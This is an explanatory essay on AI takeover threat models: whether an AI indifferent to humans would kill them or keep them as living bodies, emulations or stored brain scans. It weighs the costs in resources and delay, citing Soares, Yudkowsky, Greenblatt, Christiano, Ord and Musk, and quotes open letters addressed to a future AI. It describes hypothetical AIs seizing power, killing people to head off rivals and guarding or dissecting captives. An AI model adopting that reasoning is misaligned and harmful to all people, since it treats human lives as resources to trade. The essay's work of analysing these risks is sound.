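# Why an indifferent misaligned AI might preserve or simulate human minds

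## What an indifferent AI is, and why it would by default keep no one

AI companies train their systems to pursue chosen goals, but training can produce a system with different goals. Such a system is called *misaligned*. Many researchers worry that misaligned AIs much more capable than people could gain effectively all power on Earth, an event known as a *takeover*. The usual forecast is that humans would then go extinct as a side effect of the AI using the planet for other purposes, not because of malice. A smaller number of writers ask whether this forecast is incomplete, because an AI that cared nothing for people might still have reasons to keep some of them alive, or to keep copies or recordings of their minds. If it did, a further question is what their existence would be like.

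In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover to exclude AIs that buy their power from people and largely honour the bargain. He also excludes futures in which computer copies of human minds hold an appreciable share of the power. In the remaining cases, nobody with human interests has any leverage, so what happens to people depends on what the AI wants.

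An agent has a *final* reason for something when it wants that thing for its own sake, and an *instrumental* reason when the thing helps it obtain something else. Most people have an instrumental reason to want money and a final reason to want to be free of pain. Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant AI might want nothing except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. In the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an AI that wants as many tiny titanium cubes as possible (*Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*). It understands happiness but doesn't pursue it, because it wants only cubes. The single goal is a simplification. The same AI could have a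 rich set of preferences, satisfy most of them with the energy of a few stars, and still use every other star it reached to make cubes.

The cube maximiser is *indifferent* to people in the strict sense: human welfare has zero weight in its goals. An AI is indifferent in the loose sense if that weight is almost zero but not quite. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, for the sake of argument, an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for free people to get what they want, and which spends perhaps a billionth of the universe on it. (An AI that wants people dead is not indifferent at all. It gives them a negative weight.)

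A little notation shows why the distinction matters. Let *w* be the weight the AI puts on people, and *H* the amount of whatever it values about them that keeping them would secure. Let *b* be what keeping them contributes to the AI's other goals, and *c* what the same matter, energy and time would contribute to those goals in their best alternative use. The AI keeps people when

*b* + *wH* > *c*.

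For a strictly indifferent AI, the term *wH* is zero, so it would keep people only for instrumental reasons. They would have to be useful to it as data, as a guide to how human minds behave, or as goods to trade. For a loosely indifferent AI, a small final preference for keeping people can be enough if *c* is also small.

### How indifference leads to extinction

Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would by default keep no one, but he limits the argument to an AI that is strictly indifferent. He starts from Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else."

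Soares guesses, from memory and without rechecking the sum, that burning the biosphere would yield about as much energy per square metre as ten days of sunlight. Even that small amount could be useful to an AI trying to acquire as much matter as possible. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the AI loses some matter with every delay, and a burst of early energy could speed up its thinking or its space probes. Asteroids and the Sun hold vastly more energy, but the AI can use them and the biosphere too. It would take the biosphere as long as doing so yielded more energy than the extraction used up.

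Even if an indifferent AI left the biosphere alone, it would still have a use for the Sun. The Earth would freeze once the AI built a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors that captures a star's whole output) or took the Sun apart.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with much of the post, wrote in a comment beneath it that the by-products of rapid industrial growth are a more plausible and much more important danger than the Dyson sphere. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, machinery that copies itself exponentially fast, run by something that thinks at superhuman speed, could release enough waste and heat to make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Like the loss of the Sun, this would kill people without the AI targeting them.

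In Soares's remaining step, the AI kills people deliberately. A humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real competitor. He argues that killing people is easier than making all of the AI's infrastructure safe against whatever they might build next, and easier than monitoring clever people who are trying to avoid it. This seems to be the weakest step in his argument once the takeover is complete. Another commenter pointed out that several superintelligent guards per person would take few resources compared with feeding the person, because the guards would be copies of machinery that the AI already has everywhere. The worry about rivals is stronger during the takeover, when the AI is weaker and its control is less certain.

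All of this rests on the premise that certain intermediate aims, such as gathering resources, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom named this the instrumental convergence thesis. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes it as the most common reason for expecting a misaligned AI to disempower humanity. The thesis applies even to modest goals. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for those resources.

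Philosophers have disputed the thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of it and discusses 2024 work in which Gallow accepts that some aims are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) identifies a gap in Bostrom's wording between the claim that power would help an agent reach its goal and the claim that the agent will pursue power. For example, a violinist could give more concerts if she owned the concert hall, but few violinists try to buy one.

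These objections mainly concern whether a takeover happens at all. An AI that has taken over has evidently sought power already, but we don't know whether it would then expand its industry at full speed. Greenblatt accepts that it might not want to, but he doesn't think this makes a big difference. If several AIs share power, only one needs to want fast growth for it to happen, unless the others reach an agreement with it or fight it. An AI with slower plans could still kill people while carrying them out.

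The conditional claim looks solid. Even Greenblatt, who finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, agrees that everyone would die if the AIs held effectively all power and had no motive, internal or external, to keep people alive. Soares stresses that the post does not argue that an AI would be indifferent, which is a separate premise. Christiano disputes that premise because he expects many AIs to care at least slightly.

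The gains in Soares's argument are very small next to the resources of the universe. Their size doesn't matter for a strictly indifferent AI that gets nothing out of people, because any positive *c* is greater than zero. But because the gains are so small, a very small *b* or *wH* could reverse the result.

### Horses, cows and better substitutes

Soares argues that usefulness protects animals from humans only until humans have a better substitute, and he gives horses and cows as examples. The horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile, and the horses that remain are there largely because some people like having them around, which is a final reason to keep them. Cows are still numerous because nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful than a cow. Soares expects that their numbers might also collapse if cultured meat becomes cheap. A limit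 of human technology protects cows, and an AI far beyond human technology would not have that limit. He writes that it would take you apart once it could turn your atoms into "an even better trading partner."

MIRI argues that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage does not hold when the stronger party would gain more by overpowering its partner than by trading. The law is economists' standard reply to the fear of becoming useless. It says that even a party that is worse at everything can gain from trade, because the stronger party does better to concentrate on what it does best and trade for the rest. But a human worker needs food, land and breathable air. If the AI can turn those resources into computers that do more work than the human did, trade is the worse option for the AI.

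Katja Grace (2023), in a post to which Soares was partly replying, disputed the common argument that AIs wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. Grace estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, which is probably cheaper than a human sweeper. She concludes that the obstacle is communication, since people cannot tell ants what they want done or promise to pay for it, whereas an AI could tell people. This is a good point about the period in which humans can still do things that AIs cannot, and it may be a reason to expect some trade then. But Grace grants that AI systems will probably do everything humans do eventually, and Soares's argument concerns what happens from then on.

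In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares generalize the lesson of the horse. They respond to a hope they often encounter, that an AI would keep humans because humans serve something it values. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI that valued simplicity would love humans because they are good at simplifying things. The company xAI has said that an AI devoted to truth would want to keep people around because they generate truths. Yudkowsky and Soares test this reasoning with a less flattering value, symmetry. Humans have two matching halves and manufacture many wheels, so by the same reasoning an AI that loved symmetry would spare them.

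An AI that valued symmetry would not keep humans for that reason, because the atoms in a human body can form far more symmetrical things, and factories can make symmetrical objects such as wheels without people. Even if the AI had a peculiar notion of symmetry on which humans scored very highly, the people now alive would not be the most symmetrical humans possible, so it would do better to clone the best specimen or engineer new ones. It would also have no reason to let them wander about, since storing them closer together would leave room for more. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to egg farming. People have no cheaper source of eggs than hens, so they keep enormous numbers of hens, in conditions chosen to produce eggs cheaply.

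The argument therefore has separate conclusions about whether any humans would exist, whether they would be the humans alive today, and whether they would live well. An AI might have reason to keep the species going without keeping anyone now alive, or to keep present people alive without making them comfortable.

The companion page *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* adds some evidence from narrow tasks. In chess, a human working with an AI beats a human alone but loses to the AI alone. Doctors who combine their judgment with an AI's often diagnose worse than the AI alone. If the AI needs varied perspectives, it can design minds that differ from one another far more than humans do. The chess and medical results show only that human help can add nothing or make results worse on particular tasks. Applying them to every task is an extrapolation, though a natural one for an AI assumed to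 outperform people at everything.

### What a reason for keeping people must do, and what it might keep

An AI with no final preference about people themselves would depart from this default only if people, or information taken from them, were the best available means to one of its goals. Their advantage over other means would have to outweigh the other uses of the resources they consume. The AI would also have to recognise this in time. If it discovered the value of human brains only after its factories had overheated the planet, there might be none left.

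The efficiency argument is strongest when the AI wants something that many things can supply, such as energy, labour or symmetry. It is much weaker when the AI wants something specific to humans. A collector who wants a Vermeer will not accept a better painting by someone else. An AI is in a similar position if it has a question about how human brains actually work, or a customer who insists on the originals. Yudkowsky and Soares accept something close to this. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* they say they can't rule out an AI keeping records of people, and that the most plausible story they know in which humanity lives on is one where aliens later buy those records.

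As that story suggests, "keeping humans" need not mean keeping anyone in the flesh. There are four forms of preservation to tell apart:

- *Living bodies* are people kept biologically alive, as a zoo keeps animals. Greenblatt imagines an AI that boils the oceans and houses people in a shelter.
- A *running emulation* is a working computer copy of a particular human brain. Old video games offer a rough parallel: the console went to landfill decades ago, and the game still responds to every button on a modern laptop.
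- A *human model* is any computation that predicts what a human would do, whether or not it copies a brain. A phone keyboard that guesses the next word is a crude one. A superintelligence could build models so detailed that it would be hard to say how they differed from emulations.
- A *stored record* is a brain scan, or data about a person, that nobody runs, like a reel of film in a drawer. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a digital file of how a person's atoms used to be arranged.

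A mind stored as a file presumably experiences nothing, while a running emulation might experience as much as the person it copies. Greenblatt counts scanning and emulating someone without consent as death, unless the person would be fine with it on reflection. By that definition, an AI could kill everyone even if it preserved every human mind.

A strictly indifferent AI would not prefer any form of preservation for the humans' sake. It would choose whichever form met its goals with the fewest resources. If it could learn what it needed as well from a scan as from a living person, it would keep the scan.

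## What it would cost to keep humans, and in what form

An AI that keeps people gives up *c*, whatever the same matter, energy and time would have done for its other goals. Pessimists and optimists about human survival agree that *c* is a tiny share of what the AI could eventually have. They disagree about whether the AI would have any reason to keep people that outweighs *c*, which depends partly on what exactly it would be keeping.

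### Sunlight

An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors but left a gap for the Earth would lose a little under half a billionth of the energy it could otherwise collect. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometres, at a distance *d* of 150 million kilometres. At that distance the Sun's light has spread over an area of 4π*d*², and the Earth catches π*r*² of it, which is a share of *r*²/4*d*², or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

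In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky answers people who expect superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares the sunlight an AI would lose by sparing Earth to $77 of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman, which is the same share. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not send you $77.

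The comparison does defeat that argument, because an agent with no interest in a purpose won't spend even a tiny fraction of its wealth on it. But this doesn't show that an AI with some slight reason to spare the Earth would deny it sunlight, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it would. He writes that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but that "if he wanted to" is "doing almost all of the work".

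Commenters objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so it was correct to guess that he would spare something for the less fortunate. Yudkowsky answers that this doesn't mean any particular person can expect a gift. At $77 each, Arnault would run out of money before he had made three billion gifts, and there are far more than three billion things he could spend it on. One commenter thought the request was for people to keep something they already have. The AI would still need a motive to grant that, but it does seem easier to grant, since the AI has to do something about the humans in its way, while Arnault never has to think about the person asking.

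People could also live on much less than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, less than five millionths of that sunlight. Food, air and warmth would take more, but even if they took a thousand times more, the total would be under half a percent.

### Delay

An AI that could leave the solar system would have much more at stake than sunlight. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that anything setting out from the Earth today could only ever reach places within about 16.5 billion light-years, a region containing some 20 billion galaxies. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the power of all the stars in those galaxies. Leaving a gap in the AI's solar collectors to let that light through would not noticeably delay its expansion either. If the AI's working speed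 were proportional to its power supply, a hundred-year project would take 1.4 seconds longer.

The AI would lose more from delay. To keep the Earth from overheating, it would have to build more slowly, at least until it had moved its factories into space, and in the meantime galaxies would move out of its reach. Ord finds that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, a loss of roughly three galaxies.

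This figure is easy to check. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats the maximum reach as a travel distance of about 16.6 billion light-years, which any delay shortens by the distance light would have covered in that time. A year's delay therefore shortens it by one light-year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the share of volume lost is three times 1/16.6 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion, and a day's delay about half a trillionth.

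In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would slow the AI's industry by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He puts the cost at well under a billionth of the resources that AIs will ever reach. Ord's rate bears him out, since even a full year would cost only a fifth of a billionth. In his comment beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. Those shares correspond to delays of five years and a little under two days. (A trillionth of humanity's own resources, he notes, is about $100 a year.)

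Both men are guessing at the length of the delay. Christiano thinks it would be more like a month than a year, and that MIRI's picture of how fast an AI could grow implies hours or days. But the conclusion holds even if these guesses are far off, because the delay would have to last five years before the AI lost a billionth. The AI would gain even less by burning the biosphere for fuel. Soares thinks the biosphere holds as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and if burning it brought the AI's whole expansion forward by ten days, the gain would be about five trillionths.

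All this assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating as the standard cosmological model predicts. Without acceleration, according to Ord, there might be no limit to the galaxies a civilisation could reach. It would then presumably lose much less by delaying. With stronger acceleration than in the standard model, he says, space would tear everything apart within a finite time. An AI would then have more reason to hurry. A given delay loses nearly the same proportion of what the AI's probes could have reached at any probe speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

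### Bodies, emulations and files

Greenblatt also ranks the ways of keeping people by the share of the AI's resources each would use. Preserving the Earth would use the most, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boil would use less, and keeping them only as emulations might use a trillionth or less. He doesn't derive these figures, but estimates of what brain emulation requires give some idea of whether they are reasonable.

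*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that a map of one human brain's wiring would fill between 1 petabyte and 100 exabytes, depending on how much the images can be compressed. Maps for 8 billion people would fill 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁹ bytes, between 500 and 50 million times all the digital storage in the world in 2025. An advanced AI might need only a modest amount of matter to store them. DNA stores a byte in a few hundred atoms. A device that used a million carbon atoms per byte, thousands of times more than DNA, could store the smaller amount in 160 tonnes and the larger in a cube about 200 metres across.

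Such a map might not be enough to simulate a person. Nobody yet knows which biological details matter, and researchers can't reliably infer how neurons behave from how they connect. The computing requirement is therefore also very uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for one brain, taken from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and expect no precise figure until researchers agree on how much detail is enough.

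A high-end AI chip of recent years performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and draws about 700 watts. At the bottom of the range, each person would need one chip, and emulating humanity would take about seven times the power that human bodies use. At the top, it would take the output of 14 Suns. Simplified simulations have already reached human scale. In 2024, Lu and colleagues ran one on 14,000 chips, which at 700 watts each would draw 100,000 times as much power as a living body. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator for 100 trillion synapses, a common estimate for the human brain. But matching the brain's size doesn't make a simulation a copy of anyone. Zanichelli and colleagues use two models for their own estimates, and even the more detailed one leaves out long-term changes in synapses, so an emulation built that way couldn't form new memories.

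On present hardware, emulations would probably use more power than bodies. They would still take fewer resources overall, as Greenblatt ranks them, because they don't need a habitable planet. Power is a trivial part of the total in the long run. Even 14 Suns are only about 10⁻¹⁹ of the starlight within reach, whereas a two-day delay would lose a trillionth of it.

The AI also wouldn't have to run the simulated minds at full speed, or soon. It could store everyone now and decide later whether to run them. Ord notes that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, so an AI that waited for the universe to cool might get a trillion times as much computation from the same energy, though some physicists have questioned the benefit of waiting.

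Scanning is more likely to cause a delay. The brain-emulation report considers imaging a whole human brain in roughly a year, with heavy investment. Under current methods, technicians fix the dead brain chemically and then slice it, so only a record of the person remains. An AI in a hurry could fix the brains immediately and slice them later. Eight billion fixed brains would fit in a cube about 220 metres across and would not need breathable air.

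### The cheapest form that satisfies the motive

For any form of preservation, *c* is the sum of the resources it uses, the delay it causes and the risk that the people kept will make trouble. An AI keeps people only if its motive for doing so outweighs *c*. It uses the form with the lowest *c* that satisfies the motive, unless another form satisfies the motive enough better to justify a higher *c*. Likewise, if a thousand brains would be enough, the AI has no reason to keep 8 billion.

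Imagine two AIs with equally strong motives. Each would give up at most 10⁻¹¹ of everything it could reach to satisfy its motive, which is about what it would lose from an 18-day delay. The first wants a complete archive of the planet it came from, including human brains. Suppose that preserving everyone's brain for later scanning delays its factories by two days. It would lose about a trillionth of what it could reach, roughly a tenth of the most it would give up for the archive, so it makes the archive. It doesn't run the minds or feed the bodies, because it would gain nothing more from either.

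The second AI wants the people who were alive at the takeover to go on living in their own bodies, so an archive is worthless to it. It needs shelters, and if building them delays its factories by a month, it loses 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, which is more than it would give up for this motive. Most people die, even though this AI has the kinder motive. It might still save a few thousand if a small shelter took only days to build. If the motive were ten times as strong, it would shelter everyone, but it might still boil the oceans, since the people could live without them.

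Weak motives will therefore tend to lead an AI to store people as files. Living people will survive only if the AI cares specifically about them, and enough to pay for keeping them alive. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI might care enough to pay a dollar for your survival, but that this wouldn't be enough. Once its industry is taking the Earth apart, air and food are no longer free, and a dollar won't buy you a place in a space habitat. That is right, but the estimates above suggest that keeping people alive would still take only a very small share of an AI's wealth, provided it is patient, has no competitors and feels safe.

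### When a tiny cost stops being tiny

Every figure so far measures a delay against the resources the AI would collect over billions of years, but a delay would matter more to an impatient AI. If it valued each year's results 1% less than those of the year before, a month's delay would lose it about 8 parts in 10,000 of the total value, some 50 million times the loss at Ord's rate. Greenblatt expects very small motives to fail once a month's delay loses the AI much more than a millionth of that value. He adds that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because the AI has less to gain from a distant future and more reason to accept a deal with people now.

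Competition could make keeping humans alive a much larger sacrifice. Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Moving a few days faster gains the AIs almost nothing as a group, but it can win one of them a much larger share. Suppose that two equal AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to their size. If one of them pauses for a month to build shelters, it ends up with a third instead of a half. It loses a sixth of the reachable universe, ten billion times what a lone AI would give up.

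The two AIs could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, so the danger comes from AIs that can't make or enforce such an agreement. Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI can fairly easily gain a decisive advantage.

An AI could also have a slight wish to keep humans but never act on it. Redwood Research points out that people and organisations almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities unlike anything else they are doing, because the trouble of organising them outweighs the benefit. Greenblatt considers this failure plausible but unlikely for an AI, since one in the middle of a vast industrial expansion might be better able than people to handle small side projects.

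The surviving humans might also build a rival. Ord, writing about human civilisation, remarks that a year's delay is worth accepting if it improves the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. The same tradeoff applies to an AI. If keeping people carried a one in 5 billion chance of losing everything to a superintelligence they built, that risk would be as bad for the AI as a year's delay.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who agrees with nearly all of Christiano's comment, was the commenter who told Soares that guards would take few resources. He adds that the guards could also staff the human habitat. Even if they used a thousand times as much power as the people they watched, they would take only two trillionths of the Sun's output.

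Guards can't guarantee that nothing gets past them. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and bring the chance of serious inconvenience from humans to much less than a billionth. If he is right, the remaining risk is small, but it could still be the AI's largest expected loss from keeping humans, because a one in a billion chance of losing everything is as bad as a five-year delay. The size of the risk depends on how much the AI trusts its own security, and an AI that has only just won control may not trust it much. It could avoid the risk by keeping humans only as stored brain records, which can't build anything until someone runs them.

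## Humans as a source of data and experiments

An AI that had just taken over would not yet have all the information it would later find useful. Some of the missing information might concern people, such as how evolved minds work or how a civilisation responds to shortages. If the AI killed everyone and destroyed the bodies, it would permanently lose most of the evidence. So even an AI with no concern for people might use some resources to preserve that evidence until it knew whether it needed it.

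In decision theory, the *value of information* is the expected benefit of learning something before you decide. *Option value* is what you gain by keeping a choice open until you have learned more, and it matters most when one of the options is irreversible. Someone clearing a dead relative's house might keep a box of unlabelled keys for this reason. The box takes up a little shelf space, but one of the keys might open a locked cupboard found later and save a locksmith's bill. Keeping the box makes sense if the chance of that, times the bill, is more than the shelf space is worth.

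For the AI, let *p* be the chance that it will later need humans for something that nothing else could do as cheaply. Let *R* be what their absence would then cost it, meaning the cost of recreating them or of doing without them, whichever is less. It keeps them if

*pR* > *c*,

where *c* is again what it gives up by keeping them now.

### What the option might be worth

By Ord's figures, a year's delay puts roughly three galaxies out of the AI's reach, so a day's delay loses about a hundredth of a galaxy. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the AI sees a one in a thousand chance that it will need to know something it could learn from humans, and that if every trace of them were gone, finding it out another way would use up 100 galaxies. Preserving the evidence is then worth a tenth of a galaxy, or about ten days' delay. The AI should therefore preserve everyone's brain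 for later scanning if that takes two days, but it should not keep 8 billion people alive if that would delay it by a month.

Once the AI has good scans, living people are worth far less to it, because it could rebuild people from the scans later, when it had far more resources. Suppose rebuilding them took the entire output of 1,000 stars like the Sun, which is about as much as the AI would lose from a two-second delay during its early expansion. Since it has only a one in a thousand chance of needing to rebuild anyone, it should accept a delay of at most two thousandths of a second to keep people alive.

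The scans might lack something essential. If the AI thinks there is a one in ten chance of that, living people are worth a tenth of the evidence's original value, or about a day's delay. That might justify a small shelter, but not one that holds everybody.

An AI with galaxies at its disposal would have enough energy to build almost anything it had the plans for, including humans. Recreating them would become difficult or impossible if the information needed to do so were lost.

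### Letters to a future AI

Several people have put the option-value argument to the AI itself, in open letters that they hope will end up in its training data. The best known is *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* by Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023), posted on the online forum LessWrong. It assumes that the AI reading it neither loves nor hates people. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now, and that some of what it learns might give it a reason to want humans. The AI could kill humans and revive them later, but Miller and colleagues ask whether it is sure that this would take fewer resources than never killing them. They add that revived humans would trust the AI less.

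They also suggest that the AI may not fully understand its own goals, since training could have shaped them in ways it hasn't noticed. It might kill everyone and then discover that it had wanted them alive. This uncertainty is probably a better reason for caution than gaps in its knowledge of the world, because no amount of engineering skill would let an AI work out what it wants.

The letter's fallback request is that an AI determined to kill people should first make sure it can bring them back. This undermines much of the case for keeping anyone alive, because an AI that had scanned everyone thoroughly could meet the request and then kill them all.

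Miller and colleagues took the option-value argument from Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021). Turchin thinks the AI would gain a little from preserving people, and that the atoms in their bodies would be worth far less to it than that small gain. He addresses the message to a young AI, one that is above human level but still improving itself. The argument suits that stage because the AI's uncertainty is then at its greatest, but that is also when a delay would be most dangerous to an AI with rivals. Comparing the gain with the value of the atoms also understates what the AI would give up, because it would lose much more from slowing its factories than from sparing people's bodies.

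In *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) reworks the letter and extends its plea to include the living systems that support humanity. He adds that humans are a real example of an advanced evolved species, so data about them might help an AI that later met other biological intelligences. He also suggests that humans may process information in a way that complements the AI's. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* similarly proposes that people could notice blind spots in the AI's thinking.

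A counter-letter on LessWrong, also addressed to a future AI, replies that Miller and colleagues give no calculation showing that recreating humanity would take more resources than preserving it. It accepts that the AI might later have a use for humans, but argues that a few thousand would be enough, just as conserving the three-toed sloth doesn't require a billion sloths. The AI could keep these humans on a space station and shut off the air if they rebelled. If it wanted to study dreams or other peculiarities of biological brains, it could keep the brains without the bodies.

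The counter-letter is right about the numbers and that the calculation is missing. Its objection to the claim is the amount of resources needed to sustain 8 billion people, which is large by human standards but trivial by the AI's. The stronger objection is that the AI can store the plans.

Chakrabarti wants billions of humans because he thinks that a few people in a very large population produce ideas unlike anyone else's, and that the rest sustain the civilisation and gene pool from which those few come. If the AI wanted original ideas from humans, the size of the population would matter. But many kinds of mind could supply original ideas, and an AI able to design minds could presumably get more variety that way than by waiting for human geniuses to be born.

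One commenter answered Miller and colleagues in the voice of a "squiggle maximizer", an AI that wants only to make as many of some trivial shape as possible. It would probably keep humans in some form while it was unsure of the best strategy, since they take few resources. But it would make working out that strategy its first priority, and after that its uncertainty would no longer protect anyone. In the formula, *p* falls as the AI learns. This is a serious problem for people who depend on the AI for air and food, but much less so for a stored record, which takes so few resources that even a tiny remaining *p* might justify keeping it.

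### What living people could show that a record could not

A brain scan records one moment, and a map of the wiring may not show how the neurons behave. If the AI couldn't work that out from scans, it would have to watch some brains working before it sliced them up to scan them. It would also need living people to check its emulations against. For example, if an emulation of someone forgot a new face within a week, the AI would have to find out whether the original person would have forgotten it too.

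Records of human history are similarly limited because they show only what people did under the conditions that actually occurred. To learn what people would have done under other conditions, the AI would have to run experiments, and some questions would require groups of people, children growing up, or several generations.

Emulations would suit most of these experiments better than living people would. An experimenter can surprise a living person with a particular event only once, but an AI could save an emulation's state, surprise the emulation, record the response, then restore the saved state and try something else. It could also give one copy a treatment and leave an identical copy alone, so that any difference between them would come from the treatment or from randomness built into the simulation. It would therefore not need to test many people to average out the differences between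 them, as human scientists do. Living people would mainly be useful early on, until the AI trusted its emulations.

The AI also wouldn't need many human subjects. If it estimates the average of a trait by measuring *n* people chosen at random, the expected squared error is *s*²/*n*, where *s*² is the trait's variance among people. One more subject reduces that error by *s*²/(*n*(*n* + 1)), so the second person removes half of *s*² and the thousand-and-first removes about a millionth of it. A larger sample helps more with rare traits. With 1,000 subjects, the AI has about a 95% chance of including someone with a trait that three people in a thousand have. For a trait found in one person in a million, it would need about 3 million subjects to have the same chance. But it could find most rare traits by searching the stored scans of everyone, without keeping anyone alive.

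In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online resource for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how an agent with enough resources would eventually stop experimenting. They imagine a superintelligence that has a billion galaxies and wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, as tasty as possible. It might use up one whole galaxy over a million years trying every plausible recipe once. When the expected gain from another recipe became negligible, it would switch abruptly to the best one it had found and make only that until the end of time.

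Even an AI that gave only a billionth of its resources to exploration would be setting aside more than Greenblatt thinks it would take to preserve the Earth. But humans would have to compete for those resources with every other experiment, and after a million years of observing people, another million would probably teach the AI less than almost any experiment it hadn't tried. If it wanted to know how intelligence evolves, it might learn more by evolving some from scratch than by studying a species whose intelligence had already evolved.

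An existing colony might last for some time after it had stopped being very informative, because the AI would gain little by shutting it down. The bodies of 10,000 people use about a megawatt, roughly the average output of one large wind turbine. Even a thousand times that would be a tiny fraction of the power available to an AI that could draw on the Sun. The AI might still shut the colony down if it thought the people could cause trouble, or if it wanted the habitat for a different experiment.

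### Curiosity as a goal

An AI could also want knowledge for its own sake, not only as a means to something else. Facts about people would then be worth having even if they weren't useful, though the AI might still give human welfare no weight.

When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in 2023, he made curiosity its safety strategy. He said that a "maximally curious" AI, one trying to understand the universe, would be in favour of humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He added that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He called this the best idea he had for AI safety, and preferred it to programming a morality into the AI because someone would have to choose whose morality to use.

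Musk repeated this view in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October 2026, in which he again named truth-seeking and curiosity as the principles he would build into an AI. According to an edited Chinese version of the interview in 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he said that a curious AI would naturally regard human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution, and that a humanity spread over several planets would be far richer in information than a dead universe. *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), in 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports a more cautious claim, that such an AI might prefer to see humans go on developing. Musk also doubted that people could stay in control of an intelligence a million times greater than theirs. He expected it to treat them much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, and mostly leave them alone.

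The trouble with Musk's argument is that it compares humanity with an empty planet like Mars. As with symmetry, the AI would compare humans with the most interesting thing it could make from the same matter.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity is rarely good for the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or make half of humanity happy and keep the other half as a control group. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, but they then went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat would swim before it drowned.

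Alexander also doubts that the AI would study people by leaving their society intact. It might learn more by dissecting a few thousand of them and then running simulations, without caring whether the simulated people were conscious. If crude simulations took fewer resources, it might use those, with people as simple as the citizens of the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic. He predicts that it would scan everyone, destroy the bodies as a nuisance, and run many rough simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones. Then it would simulate a trillion other kinds of intelligent being, lose interest in all of them, and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

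His second objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI the right kind of curiosity. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many goals could produce that behaviour. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system would explore eagerly during training, but later it might empty the solar system so that nothing was left for it to learn. An AI that measured interest by complexity might prefer random noise to people. Some standard mathematical measures define complexity as the length of the shortest complete description, and a random sequence has no description much shorter than itself. A human body contains a lot of repetition, so by that measure its atoms would be more interesting if the AI scrambled them.

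Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would value investigation for its own sake. Humans investigate things because they enjoy it, but an agent can do the same work by calculating the value of information. It could notice that odd discoveries sometimes prove useful in unforeseen ways, and adopt a policy of looking into strange things whenever that took few resources. It would not need to enjoy this, any more than a person needs to love opening car doors to drive to the shops. They think an AI that started out with a drive like curiosity might well replace it with the calculation, which wastes less time on things like useless puzzles. They consider this the most likely outcome but not a certain one, since training might leave an AI with some habits of investigation that it valued for their own sake.

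Their argument weakens Musk's hope more than it weakens the option-value argument. An AI with a policy of investigating strange things when doing so takes few resources would also have a reason to keep a low-resource record of a strange species. That policy wouldn't give it a reason to keep admiring the species after it had understood it.

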